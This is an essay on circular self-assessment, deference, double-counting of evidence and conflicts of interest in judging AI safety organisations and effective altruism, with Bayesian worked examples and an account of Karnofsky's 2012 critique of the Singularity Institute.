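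*Circular self-assessment* is judging one's own reliability by a test that already assumes one's conclusions are right. A group that assesses itself this way will always pass, because it always agrees with itself. Critics have seen this in the Singularity Institute's belief in its own rationality. The writer Benjamin Hoffman has made a similar charge against effective altruism, that it recommends itself.

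Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a philosophical version of this problem. Two friends watch a long series of horse races and judge who won each one, starting out with the belief that they are equally good at this. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them may reasonably be 70 percent confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will expect to have been right about 70 times and will be more than 99.9 percent sure that she has the better record. She would then conclude that she is the better judge, even though nobody has told either of them the result of any race.

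Elga says that would be absurd even if she really were the better judge. He concludes that whenever the friends disagree, each should think the other equally likely to be right, which he calls the *equal weight view*.

His argument draws on an older dispute about knowledge. According to reliabilism, a person whose colour vision is reliable can know that a wall is red just by looking at it, even without knowing that their vision is reliable. Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen objected that this makes some knowledge too easy to get. The person could look at a wall, see that it is red, and conclude that their vision was right about that wall. After doing this with enough walls, they could conclude that their vision was reliable, even though they had only checked it against itself. Vogel called this *bootstrapping*, and Cohen called what it produces *easy knowledge*.

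### Can a group that is right stand firm?

Some philosophers think that a group that has reasoned correctly may ignore its critics. On this *right-reasons view*, two sides who disagree about the same evidence are not in the same position, because at most one has read it correctly (Elga cites Thomas Kelly for this point). If the evidence supports the group's conclusion and a sceptic has misread it, the group should keep its view and the sceptic should change theirs.

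This advice has some merit. If people had to give up half their confidence whenever a clever person disagreed, they could hardly believe anything about politics or philosophy, and correct minority opinions would struggle to survive. But it is poor advice for someone who doesn't already know which side is right. A group that has misread the evidence also thinks it has read it correctly, so both sides will follow the advice by keeping their views.

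The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a person who has a perfect memory but strong evidence that somebody has tampered with it. He says this person should not trust their memory, even though nothing is wrong with it. Similarly, a group might have reasoned perfectly and still have good grounds to lower its confidence. Those grounds would be higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the group's reasoning rather than about the safeguard.

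David Christensen describes a case that seems to favour keeping your own view in a disagreement. Two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one works out that they owe $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend surely doesn't have to treat these answers as equally likely. Elga agrees, but he says this is because, before doing any sums, she would have expected that answers that look insane to her are usually wrong. If her friend finds $28 just as insane, and each of them has had to back down in about half of such disputes, then she should be only 50 percent confident in her own answer.

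People who expect an AI catastrophe and people who find the idea ridiculous often think each other's answers are insane. Unlike the friends at dinner, they don't have many settled disputes to consult.

A group can also have independent grounds for discounting a critic. In another of Elga's examples, a woman knows that her friend can't think straight in hot weather. If they disagree on a hot day, she may reasonably think her friend is mistaken, because she knew about the effect of heat before they disagreed. A group would have the same kind of grounds if it found out that a critic hadn't read the relevant research, but not merely because he denies H.

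In practice it is hard to judge someone's reliability independently of the disagreement. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann tries to set that question aside and asks how reliable Beth is in general. But they also disagree about souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about those as well. So Ann doesn't regard Beth as her equal on moral questions, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to move towards Beth's view.

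Elga uses this to explain why people who accept his view can still have opinions about controversial subjects. It also makes the reasoning circular again, because nobody has checked Ann's views about souls either. A safety group might decide that a critic is unreliable because he is wrong about how fast AI is improving, whether AI systems will have goals and whether people could switch them off. The critic can say the same about the group. Elga also accepts that if Beth has been wrong often enough about related questions, her disagreement should make Ann *more* confident. In the running example, if the group thinks someone is right only 30 percent of the time, his denial of H should raise its belief in H to 84.5 percent, as much as an unknown colleague's support did. A group that sees its critics this way can become more confident whenever they disagree with it.

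### Using the same report twice

A group can also go wrong after it has decided how far to trust someone. Suppose the colleague asserts H, and the group correctly raises the chance that he is a good judge from 50 to 57 percent. It now expects him to be right about 73 percent of the time, up from 70. Somebody then suggests that since he is more reliable than they thought, they ought to give more weight to what he told them. They go back to their original 70 percent and run the first formula again with r = 0.728:

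(0.728 × 0.7) ÷ (0.728 × 0.7 + 0.272 × 0.3) ≈ 86 percent.

The right answer was 84.5. The group used his report to raise its trust in him, then used that higher trust to give the same report more weight. This is *double use of evidence*, because he gave them only one report.

Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake *pre-screening*. A person who pre-screens uses an expert's statements to judge whether the expert is credible, then decides what to believe as if that credibility had been known all along. The mistake is easy to make because checking a source before relying on it is normally good practice.

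An error of less than two points hardly matters, but it pushes the group towards what it already believes, because the group gives slightly too much weight to agreement and slightly too little to disagreement. If the colleague denies H, the group's confidence in H should fall to 50 percent. If the group first lowers its opinion of him to 40 percent and then uses that lower figure to weigh his denial, its confidence falls only to 54 percent.

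Suppose two colleagues speak, one asserting H and the other denying it, and the group knows equally little about both. Their reports should cancel out and leave the group's confidence in H at 70 percent. A group that pre-screens each speaker becomes more confident in either order, ending at 79 percent if the supporter speaks first and 74 percent if the critic does.

A rival group could start at 30 percent and make the same mistake. If both groups hear the supporter and then the critic, the first goes from 70 to 79 percent and the second from 30 to 26, so they end up further apart after hearing the same two people. An earlier version of the paper by Hsiaw and Cheng lists some effects of this kind: first impressions of an expert's credibility produce long-lasting disagreements, and undeserved distrust of an expert is hard to undo.

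### What happens over many rounds

The examples so far involve one or two reports, but people in a field like AI safety talk to each other for years. Researchers have simulated what happens over many conversations when people judge their sources by their own beliefs.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated people who worked alone and didn't know how good their evidence was. Some kept a fixed level of trust in it, while others revised their trust according to how well each piece fitted what they believed. After ten pieces of evidence, the two kinds did about equally well, though the revisers did slightly worse when the evidence was good. The revisers did better than the others when they started with accurate background knowledge of how often such claims were true, but large errors were still common. In their later paper, von Sydow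 and colleagues described the earlier results as disastrous for this method of revising trust.

The later paper simulated a network of 50 people who could each talk to a few neighbours. The claim they considered was always true. In each round, each person had a 10 percent chance of receiving evidence, which in the most interesting version supported the claim 66 percent of the time. People who were confident enough sometimes told their neighbours what they thought, and the neighbours revised both their belief in the claim and their trust in the speaker.

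After about 20 of the simulation's 50 rounds, the people who talked and revised their trust were closer to the truth on average than people who did only one of these things or neither. Later, the people who talked but kept their trust fixed overtook them. Some of the networks that revised trust had split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs, even though nobody in the simulation had a salary, a donor or a reputation to protect. Each camp had learned to treat the other's reports as worthless or even as evidence for its own side.

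Talking also made people's views more alike within each network and less alike between networks. Agreement within a network could therefore mean that its members had found the truth or had settled on a mistake.

The researchers wrote that they couldn't fully agree on how to interpret the results. They noted that reaching a belief quickly can be useful when the belief is about a danger, such as a tiger in the forest. They also used only a few settings, and real people can sometimes check directly whether a belief is true.

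Some models build in the distrust more directly. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) describes one by O'Connor and Weatherall in which people treat evidence as certain if it is their own or comes from somebody with identical beliefs. Their trust in another person's evidence falls linearly as that person's beliefs get further from their own. If the distance is great enough and the mistrust strong enough, they become sure that the reported result never happened.

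### Ten colleagues and one source

Suppose that ten colleagues tell the group that H is true, and the group knows as little about each of them as it knew about the first. If they investigated separately, each report multiplies the odds of H by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3. The starting odds are also 7/3, so the final odds are

(7/3)¹¹ ≈ 11,000 to 1,

or over 99.9 percent. But if all ten are repeating something they read in the same report, then the group has heard one piece of evidence ten times, and it should believe H at 84.5 percent. By counting them as independent it has turned a chance of error of about one in six into one in 11,000.

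Elga argues that if 99 people whom someone regards as their equals all disagree with them, that person's own careful thinking should count for only a hundredth of the total, harsh as that seems. The argument assumes that the 99 assessed the question independently, which is unlikely if they work in the same field, went to the same conferences and learned the subject from the same few books.

A student who planned to help recruit AI safety researchers said their opinions on which research was promising were "entirely copied from a specific Berkeley bubble". The student also worried that everyone in effective altruism assumed somebody else had worked out the big questions, when nobody had. Even a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy might be assuming that Holden Karnofsky had worked them out.

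Someone who worked on preventing biological catastrophes gave the encouraging reply that people at Open Philanthropy openly said they could be completely wrong about large strategic questions. It was slightly alarming, though, that the writer had personally spent dozens of hours, not hundreds, on several such questions and had come away with "working hypotheses". Having working hypotheses seems perfectly reasonable. But if fifty people adopt a colleague's hypothesis and report it as their own opinion, a newcomer will see what looks like a consensus of fifty-one people.

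If five forecasters all extrapolate from METR's measurements of what AI systems can do, their agreement can't show that the measurements are a good guide to the future, because each of them assumed it. Sharing a source can still be reasonable, since those may be the best measurements available.

Another reader, who was building simulations of deference, suggested as a remedy that people tell each other what they think from their own evidence, and keep this separate from what they believe after taking everyone else's views into account. The community can then pool the independent opinions, and people can defer to the pooled result when they have to act. In the reader's early findings, problems arose when people lost track of which kind of opinion they were hearing. In practice, someone who has spent five years in a community may struggle to tell which of their opinions rest on their own evidence.

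### Pride in thinking well

Clever people may be no better than others at noticing these mistakes in themselves. In 2012 the psychologists West, Meserve and Stanovich published two studies of the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see biases more readily in other people than in oneself. The blind spot appeared for many classic biases, and it was no smaller, and if anything larger, in people who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. A group of very able people can know a lot about bias and still look for it in others rather than in themselves, like the students in the bargaining experiments who thought that only their opponents would be biased.

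Belonging to a thoughtful group might even make this worse. One member of the effective altruism community noticed that its reputation for clear thinking made it tempting to stop checking things. In this member's experience, feeling more rational than the average person reliably led to thinking less clearly.

People disagree about whether a culture that prizes rationality should get credit for it. Many people in AI safety belong to the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking. A forecaster with a strong record wrote that small groups which feel superior to outsiders aren't usually known for dispassionately examining beliefs central to their identity. He allowed that the rationalists could be an exception because they value changing one's mind so highly, and his own views on AI risk had recently moved towards theirs. Somebody replied that people who feel good about changing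 their minds will do it more often, and that this tends to lead towards the truth. Both are plausible guesses about psychology, but neither person had measured anything.

Some groups offer their appetite for criticism as evidence that they reason well. A reader of the 2021 essay on motivated reasoning in effective altruism caught himself doing this. He felt a strong urge to upvote any comment with some substantive criticism of the movement, then felt proud to belong to a community that upvoted criticism, and realised that the pride was partly tribal. He wondered whether the essay would have been so popular if it had come from an outsider, been ruder and left out the author's points of agreement with effective altruism.

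Some invented figures illustrate his doubt. Suppose a community that takes criticism seriously has a 90 percent chance of applauding an essay like that one, and a community that merely enjoys seeming self-critical has an 80 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so an observer who thought the two kinds of community equally likely should raise their probability that this one takes criticism seriously from 50 percent to about 53 percent. It is hard to think of realistic figures that would make applause very informative. Changing an expensive decision would be stronger evidence, since people who only enjoy seeming self-critical would rarely do it.

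### An argument about effective altruism in 2026

A forum post called *effective altruism has very good epistemics* set off an argument in 2026 that involved most of these problems. ("Epistemics" is the movement's word for how people form their beliefs.) Its author had started working for the research organisation Forethought and had got to know some of the movement's leaders. He found the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord brilliant and extremely careful. He wrote that more than a decade of full-time work had gone into MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He also wrote that groups of people reached these judgements through discussion, which he found reassuring because he thought crowds tend to be wiser than individuals.

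That is useful testimony about how hard these people work. But crowds are wise mainly when their members make independent mistakes, and people who have talked a question through together may all make the same one. The author already shared most of their conclusions, so he was also likely to find their reasoning impressive.

He then argued that the movement had simply been right about important things, and the quality of his examples varies a lot.

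His best example is AI. Years ago he tried to persuade his father and his classmates that AI would matter, and they mostly didn't believe him. The movement deserves credit for saying this early, since many people mocked it for that and AI is now clearly a big deal. It deserves less credit for claiming that AI might cause a catastrophe, because people who predicted that AI would be huge and wonderful were also right that it would matter, as were AI companies.

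He also pointed out that the movement had warned about pandemics before Covid. That is to its credit, but epidemiologists had been giving the same warning since before effective altruism existed. A correct prediction that many others also made is weak evidence that one group reasons unusually well.

His next example was foreign aid. Effective altruists had long stressed how much health aid mattered, and he thought the Trump administration's cuts to the American aid agency had vindicated them in the worst way. Somebody replied that this was nearly the opposite of vindication, because critics had accused the movement of treating aid as picking the best charities while ignoring politics, and politics then did more damage than those charities could repair. The same person said the author was trying too hard to find vindication even in failures.

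The author cited longtermism, the idea that making the far future go better is a top global priority, as something difficult that the movement had got right. His reasons were that the idea was unpopular and the arguments for it were really good. A critic replied that longtermism is a commitment to certain values, and that citing it as a success meant starting with the conclusion and then finding reasons to believe one had been right all along.

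The author had warned that some of his examples would be controversial, and they are still informative to some readers. If we treat the movement like the unknown colleague, with longtermism as H, a reader who gives longtermism a 70 percent probability should raise the chance that the movement is a good judge from 50 percent to 57, and a reader who gives it 30 percent should lower that chance to 40. The example will therefore please readers who already accept longtermism and put off everyone else, so it can't settle an argument between them.

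He made a better point about water. People who fear AI have a motive to believe that data centres use alarming amounts of water, but he reported that almost everyone in the movement had looked at the evidence and rejected the claim. Rejecting a convenient claim is better evidence of honesty than accepting one, and outsiders can check the figures.

He also addressed effective altruists' famous mistake of thinking well of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who turned out to be a fraud. He replied that nearly everyone had thought well of Bankman-Fried, including market investors. That is a reasonable excuse, but he should then ask whether nearly everyone else was also right each time effective altruists were.

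The replies to the post moved on to *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI might soon become superintelligent. One critic complained that the invented numbers in its model gave a false impression of rigour. Another participant thought rough numbers were better than none, but agreed that people had promoted the forecast with too much bluster. He said the forecasters had postponed their date to 2029 within months. He gave them credit for this but counted the bluster against them, so his opinion of them could have risen or fallen. By contrast, if a group takes credit for its forecasts when they come true and for its honesty when they don't, its reputation can only improve.

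(The first critic later admitted that she had used AI to find some of her sources, and that it had led her to make a false claim about a video based on the forecast. She apologised and corrected it.)

### What an independent test needs

First, something other than the group's opinion must settle whether it was right. If the question is whether a safeguard will fail within a year, somebody has to record whether it failed. It isn't enough for the group to feel afterwards that its arguments held up. It helps if the recorder has no stake in the answer, because "fail" can mean several things and someone sympathetic to the group will tend to choose the meaning that favours it.

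The group also has to write down its predictions beforehand and keep all of them. Suppose someone makes 40 predictions by flipping a coin and gets 20 right. If he publishes a list of ten correct ones, a reader who thinks those were his only predictions will calculate a likelihood ratio of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and will be 99.7 percent sure he is a good judge. Essays that look back on what the writers' own movement got right are lists of this kind, even when everything on them is true.

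The questions must be ones that good and bad reasoners would answer differently. Nearly everyone expects AI companies to release new models next year, so a correct prediction that they will has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The group can find better questions by asking its critics the same things and seeing where the answers differ. This also puts the critics' answers on record, so if the group later excuses a mistake by saying that everyone else was wrong too, others can check.

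Finally, the questions should resemble the ones on which the group wants to be trusted, and AI safety has the most trouble with this requirement. Forecasting tournaments can meet the other requirements for events in the next few years, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction. The colleague who got nine predictions out of ten right might have made them all about next year's AI models, while H is about superintelligence. If there is only an even chance that his skill carries over, and otherwise he is guessing, his support for H should move the group from 70 percent to about 84, almost exactly where the colleague with no record moved it.

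## How far an interest should lower trust in a conclusion

No one has a scored track record on superintelligence for outsiders to check, but outsiders can usually find out who funds an organisation. If a nonprofit funded by worried donors says that some AI risk is high, it would be naive to accept the claim without question, but also a mistake to ignore it, because such nonprofits are sometimes right.

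### What the announcement is worth

Suppose the outsider initially sees a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. A disinterested source would announce "high risk" with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it isn't. Out of 100 such questions, the risk is high in 20, and the source gives a warning in 18 of those. It also gives 8 false alarms among the other 80. So 18 of its 26 warnings are right, and an outsider who hears one should raise their estimate from 20 percent to 69 percent.

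The nonprofit is just as likely to announce "high risk" when the risk is high, but it also does so with probability 0.6 when the risk isn't high. It gives the same 18 correct warnings along with 48 false alarms. Only 18 of its 66 warnings are right, so an outsider who hears one should put the probability of high risk at 27 percent.

The likelihood ratio is 9 for the disinterested source and 1.5 for the nonprofit. The interest lowers the ratio only by making false alarms more common, which can happen through hiring or shaded estimates without anybody lying. If the nonprofit were certain to warn whatever the truth was, the ratio would be 1 and the outsider's probability would stay at 20 percent. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) proves something similar about a person who echoes somebody else's opinion. His agreement adds no further evidence if he is as likely to agree when the claim is false as when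 it is true.

Outsiders mostly have to guess how often an organisation would reach the same conclusion if it were false. Passive smoking is a rare case where they can count, because it is now clear that it harms people. In the 1998 comparison of review articles, 29 of the 31 by authors with tobacco ties concluded that it was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. A reader at the time who thought there was a 20 percent chance that passive smoking was harmless should have raised that estimate to 21 percent at most after reading a tobacco-linked review that reached this conclusion. The same conclusion in one of the other reviews could have justified raising it to 65 percent.

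### An interest doesn't make the claim false

The nonprofit's warning never lowered the outsider's estimate below 20 percent. Someone who hears the warning, remembers the donors and lowers their estimate to 10 percent has committed the *genetic fallacy*, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as arguing for a conclusion based solely on where a claim came from.

To justify the drop, they would need a reason to think the nonprofit warns more often when the risk is low than when it is high. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, calls a way of forming beliefs "anti-reliable" if it mostly produces false ones. He thinks this is rare, though his examples include teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable, and even a magic eight-ball gets half of its yes-or-no questions right.

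The origin of a belief matters when somebody offers the belief itself as evidence. For example, people sometimes argue that because so many able researchers worry about AI, the worry must have some basis. This assumes that a real danger best explains the worry, and a critic can answer with a better explanation, such as that worried people apply for AI safety jobs. As Klement points out, a reply like this can defeat the argument without showing that the belief is false.

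### Statements against interest

The same nonprofit announces "low risk" in 2 of the 20 cases where the risk is high and 32 of the 80 where it isn't. An outsider who hears this announcement should lower their estimate of the chance of high risk from 20 percent to about 6 percent. This inconvenient announcement changes the odds by a factor of 4, compared with 1.5 for the convenient one.

On these figures, a neutral opinion is at least as good evidence as an admission, because "low risk" from the disinterested source would take the outsider's probability of high risk below 3 percent. People sometimes treat an admission as better evidence, and the nonprofit's would be if its interest also made it very unlikely to overlook a real danger. If it warned 99 percent of the time when the risk was high, "low risk" from it should take the outsider's probability to about 0.6 percent.

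American courts usually exclude statements made outside court, but they make an exception for statements that would harm the speaker. The U.S. Supreme Court limited this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted knowing about it and said that it belonged to Fredel Williamson. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so a drug agent told the jury what he had said. The Court reasoned that admitting knowledge hurt Harris, but that blaming Williamson might have helped him, since minor participants often get shorter sentences. It also observed that mixing falsehood with damaging truth is an effective way to lie. It told the lower court to examine Harris's statements one by one, because an admission doesn't make the claims around it more credible.

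Readers of safety reports can use the same rule. If an AI company admits that its model can help hackers and adds that its safeguards are good enough, the admission is no reason to trust the claim about safeguards more. The admission may not even be against the company's interest, since calling its model dangerous could frighten customers but could also impress investors. Acts that cost a company money are harder to fake, though readers can still ask who gains from them.

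### Arguments a reader can check

So far the outsider has had only the nonprofit's word for its conclusion. If the nonprofit also gives its reasons, the outsider may be able to check them and no longer need to consider who gave them.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Anyone with only their word to go on would believe the geologist. But if both then give equally good technical arguments with accurate references, the geologist keeps only a small advantage. An expert's opinion is useful mainly as a sign that good arguments exist, so someone who has seen the arguments learns little more from it. Similarly, a reader who has checked a mathematical proof has little reason to care who paid for it.

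Few arguments about AI are like that. Yudkowsky accepts that his point only holds for readers who can follow the argument, and that an expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes a layperson's attempt to settle an expert dispute as "extremely unpromising", since laypeople lack the experts' training. Laypeople can instead judge which side argues better and infer that it knows more. Goldman calls this a very delicate matter, and notes that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot to improve it. The same caution applies to how a report is presented, since a well-funded organisation can afford to make it look good.

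Even a careful reader can check only the evidence that somebody chose to present. In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Yudkowsky describes an auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with true facts that favour box B. A curious person would list the evidence from both boxes before writing a conclusion. The arguer's conclusion depends on which owner paid more, so adding facts above it can't make it better evidence of where the diamond is.

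A coin example from *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) makes it possible to measure the discount. A coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and it is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

- If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, it is 89 percent.
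- If the speaker would always report three heads, chosen at random, whenever there were at least three, it is 59 percent.
- If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6 percent.

A fact-checker would pass the report in all three cases. Similarly, a list of alarming AI incidents or of attacks that a company's safeguards blocked may be entirely accurate, but a reader needs to know how it was compiled.

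Hearing the other side helps, and Yudkowsky thinks that two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious person when there are only two possible answers, but real problems often have more than two sides. It is commonly believed that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that a shrewd listener who knows the subject and the parties' aims may not need competition at all, while for a naive or ill-informed listener it generally isn't enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, a buyer who knows that every house has an energy rating can assume the worst about a seller who won't show it, but a buyer who has never heard of energy ratings won't know to ask.

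Yudkowsky also warns against using all this to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone annoyed by an argument probably already knows the subject, including the best points on their own side, so they can't assume there is favourable evidence they haven't seen.

### Suspicious convergence

Sometimes an outsider can spot a one-sided search from the conclusion alone. Gregory Lewis gave an example in his 2016 essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In it, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

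This would be quite a coincidence, even if what is good for the arts tends to be good for welfare. Suppose 100 charities have scores for both, with a correlation of 0.5. The best one for the arts will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Its expected welfare score is half that, 1.25 standard deviations above average, which would put it around eleventh. That is a good charity, but Oliver said it was the best, perhaps just because he likes opera.

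Lewis found similar reasoning among effective altruists. Some became convinced that the far future mattered overwhelmingly, then concluded that the best way to help it was to keep funding the same animal or poverty charities as before. They pointed out that it is hard to know what will help the far future, but didn't show that their charities' effects on it were any easier to predict. Lewis admitted he had made this kind of argument himself.

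One reader applied the idea to LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. Yudkowsky had started it partly to persuade people to fund work on safe AI, and much of the reasoning there seemed to reach that conclusion whatever its starting point. Someone in the discussion also pointed out that a suspicious conclusion can still be right. The same suspicion applies to an AI company that decides the best way to protect humanity is to build and sell the most powerful models. A useful test is whether an organisation's plans change when its beliefs do. MIRI passed this test at least once, when it gave up its main line of research and turned to warning the public.

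Insiders can reply that they reached their view by knowing more, and sometimes this is true. Lewis suggests comparing people who encountered the ideas in different orders. For example, if people who worked at an AI company before studying the risks are much less worried about them than people who studied the risks first, one group is probably biased, though the comparison wouldn't show which.

### When everyone has an interest

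People who accuse others of bias can expect to be accused of it in return. Oliver can reply to Eleanor that her idea of welfare is too narrow to include the opera. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what laypeople can do if all of the experts may be biased, and suggests that they are often in this situation. In AI they nearly always are, so accusing only one side of bias shows little. The writer Scott Alexander has made this objection in the argument over nonprofits that warn of catastrophe.

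Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose an AI company has an interest equal and opposite to the nonprofit's, so it announces "low risk" with probability 0.9 when the risk is low and 0.6 when it is high. If the nonprofit says "high", the company says "low" and they reached their views independently, the announcements cancel out and the outsider's probability of high risk stays at 20 percent. With the same two announcements, that probability falls to 4 percent if the outsider suspects only the nonprofit and treats the company as disinterested, and rises to 60 percent if the outsider suspects only the company.

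Still, interests don't always cancel, because some are larger than others. If the company would say "low" 85 percent of the time when the risk was high, its reassurance would be almost no evidence that the risk was low, and the outsider who heard both should end up at 26 percent. The size of an interest should be measured by what the people making the judgement stand to lose. An engineer whose shares are worth ten years' salary has a lot at stake, but so does the director of a tiny nonprofit whose income, friends and reputation all depend on the danger being real.

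How easily the people or organisations involved could leave the work also matters. A university statistician who helps with one safety paper can change her mind and go back to teaching. A company that has sold shares on the promise of growth can't easily announce that nobody should build its product. A grantmaker with several causes can move its money from one to another, although its AI staff may not be able to follow. A researcher who could get a better-paid job elsewhere next month is freer than either organisation, unless all of their friends would strongly disapprove of the move.

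### A procedure for readers

Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that policymakers ask whether they can make sense of the arguments, which experts seem more credible, which side has the numbers, what interests or biases are involved and how good the experts' track records are. A reader who wants to know how much the interests should count can go on as follows:

1. Write down how likely the claim seems before taking the organisation's word into account.
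2. List what the organisation, and the people who speak for it, would gain or lose by each answer. Include friends and reputation as well as money, and ask how easily they could leave.
3. Estimate how often it would make this announcement if the claim were true, and how often if it were false. It helps to find out whether it has ever published a conclusion that hurt it. Then update on the ratio.
4. Check whatever arguments are checkable. Ask how the organisation chose its evidence, and read its best-informed critic.
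5. Do the same for the other side, and use different numbers only for a reason that would persuade a supporter of either.
6. Try other plausible numbers. If the nonprofit's chance of a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, its warning should leave the outsider somewhere between 36 and 22 percent.

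## The case against research nonprofits that warn of catastrophe

In 2012 the Singularity Institute was a small charity that wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that suited humanity, and perhaps to build one before anyone else did. It also promoted rational thinking, and many of its supporters believed that its staff were unusually good at it. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the institute after repeated requests and declined to recommend it.

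### What Karnofsky wanted to see

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made technical objections as well as complaints about the organisation. Karnofsky's main technical point was that most software works as a *tool*. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An *agent* would score the routes and then drive the car along the best one. Karnofsky thought that tools were much safer, and that the institute had simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

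Karnofsky also saw no compelling evidence that the institute's staff and supporters reasoned better than other people. Supporters had pointed him to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on clear thinking. He had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he thought somebody could write enjoyable and accurate essays about rationality without being good at it, just as they could about basketball.

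He wanted objectively impressive achievements instead, such as a successful business, a prestigious award or a clear innovation. This standard came partly from Yudkowsky himself, who had told people to be careful about calling anyone a rationalist except the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". The institute, by contrast, had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

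Karnofsky expected an organisation that overrated its own reasoning to suffer in three ways, and he thought several of these problems were already visible:

1. It would doubt itself too little. When outsiders rejected its arguments, it would decide that they reasoned badly instead of improving the arguments.
2. It would hire people who shared its assumptions and take their feedback more seriously than anyone else's.
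3. It would put too much confidence in theories that nobody had tested.

The last of these worried him most in the case of AI. He imagined that the institute had built a superhuman AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the argument that it was safe. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute switched it on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

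The three problems also make each other worse. If an institute hires people who share its assumptions, its staff will find that their cleverest colleagues agree with them, and will feel even less need to test their theories. This reassurance is circular, because those colleagues started from the same assumptions.

### Whether success measures rationality

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director six months earlier, read a draft of the critique and accepted much of it. In the comments he listed recent improvements, including a donor database, a strategic plan and regular checks on the bank accounts. Yudkowsky added that these couldn't have happened without more funding.

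Muehlhauser publicly disagreed with Yudkowsky. Many of the changes had cost almost nothing and came straight from a *For Dummies* guide to nonprofits, so Muehlhauser blamed "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky then explained that he hadn't meant to blame everything on money. He said he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and the people he hoped would run it hadn't managed either.

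A director who tells potential donors this is speaking partly against his own interest. But a new director also looks better if the organisation was badly run when he arrived, and Muehlhauser went on to say that he now felt comfortable asking people to donate.

Muehlhauser (2012) replied formally two months later in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, arguing that Karnofsky was using the wrong test. Research showed that rationality predicted success only weakly, he wrote, and inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable route to it. He added that developing commercial products would mostly distract the institute from its mission, and that a forecast about the next 30 years could hardly provide quick feedback. He still thought the staff were more rational than most people, but admitted that they, himself included, had "often overestimated their own rationality".

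Karnofsky answered that among people as privileged as the institute's supporters, rationality was a strong predictor of success. Muehlhauser replied that the studies he relied on had already looked at privileged Westerners. One reader suggested that the two men meant different things by "rationality". Psychologists mostly test whether people avoid textbook errors, such as letting a random number sway their guess of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Karnofsky was thinking of practical judgement, which would include consulting one's advisers.

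Some invented figures show why the dispute matters. Suppose an observer thinks a group is equally likely to be unusually rational or ordinary, then learns that it has had no big success in ten years. If 30 percent of unusually rational groups and 20 percent of ordinary ones would have had one by then, the chance that this group is unusually rational falls from 50 percent to 47 percent. If the figures are 60 and 10 percent instead, it falls to 31 percent.

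So if Muehlhauser was right, the institute's achievements, or lack of them, were weak evidence of how rational its staff were. Karnofsky had complained that the staff believed something flattering about themselves without good evidence, though he hadn't claimed to prove that they were irrational. Muehlhauser didn't answer that complaint, because he offered no other evidence that they were more rational than most people.

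### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later Karnofsky was helping lead Open Philanthropy and considered AI risk an outstanding cause for donors. He explained this change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy.

In 2012 he had relied heavily on the silence of experts. He assumed that some group of computer scientists understood these questions, and that if they didn't endorse the institute, they must know of strong arguments against it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues weren't interested in the subject but had no particular reason for dismissing it.

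Karnofsky was most surprised by the reception of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it received a lot of praise. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky didn't see any AI researchers use his own argument about tools. After a conference on the subject, he decided the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist and the world had no real experts on AI risk.

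This is a good way to change one's mind. Karnofsky had expected something definite, and he said so when it didn't happen. But losing a reason to disbelieve the institute didn't give him a reason to believe it, since an argument that experts have never considered can still be wrong.

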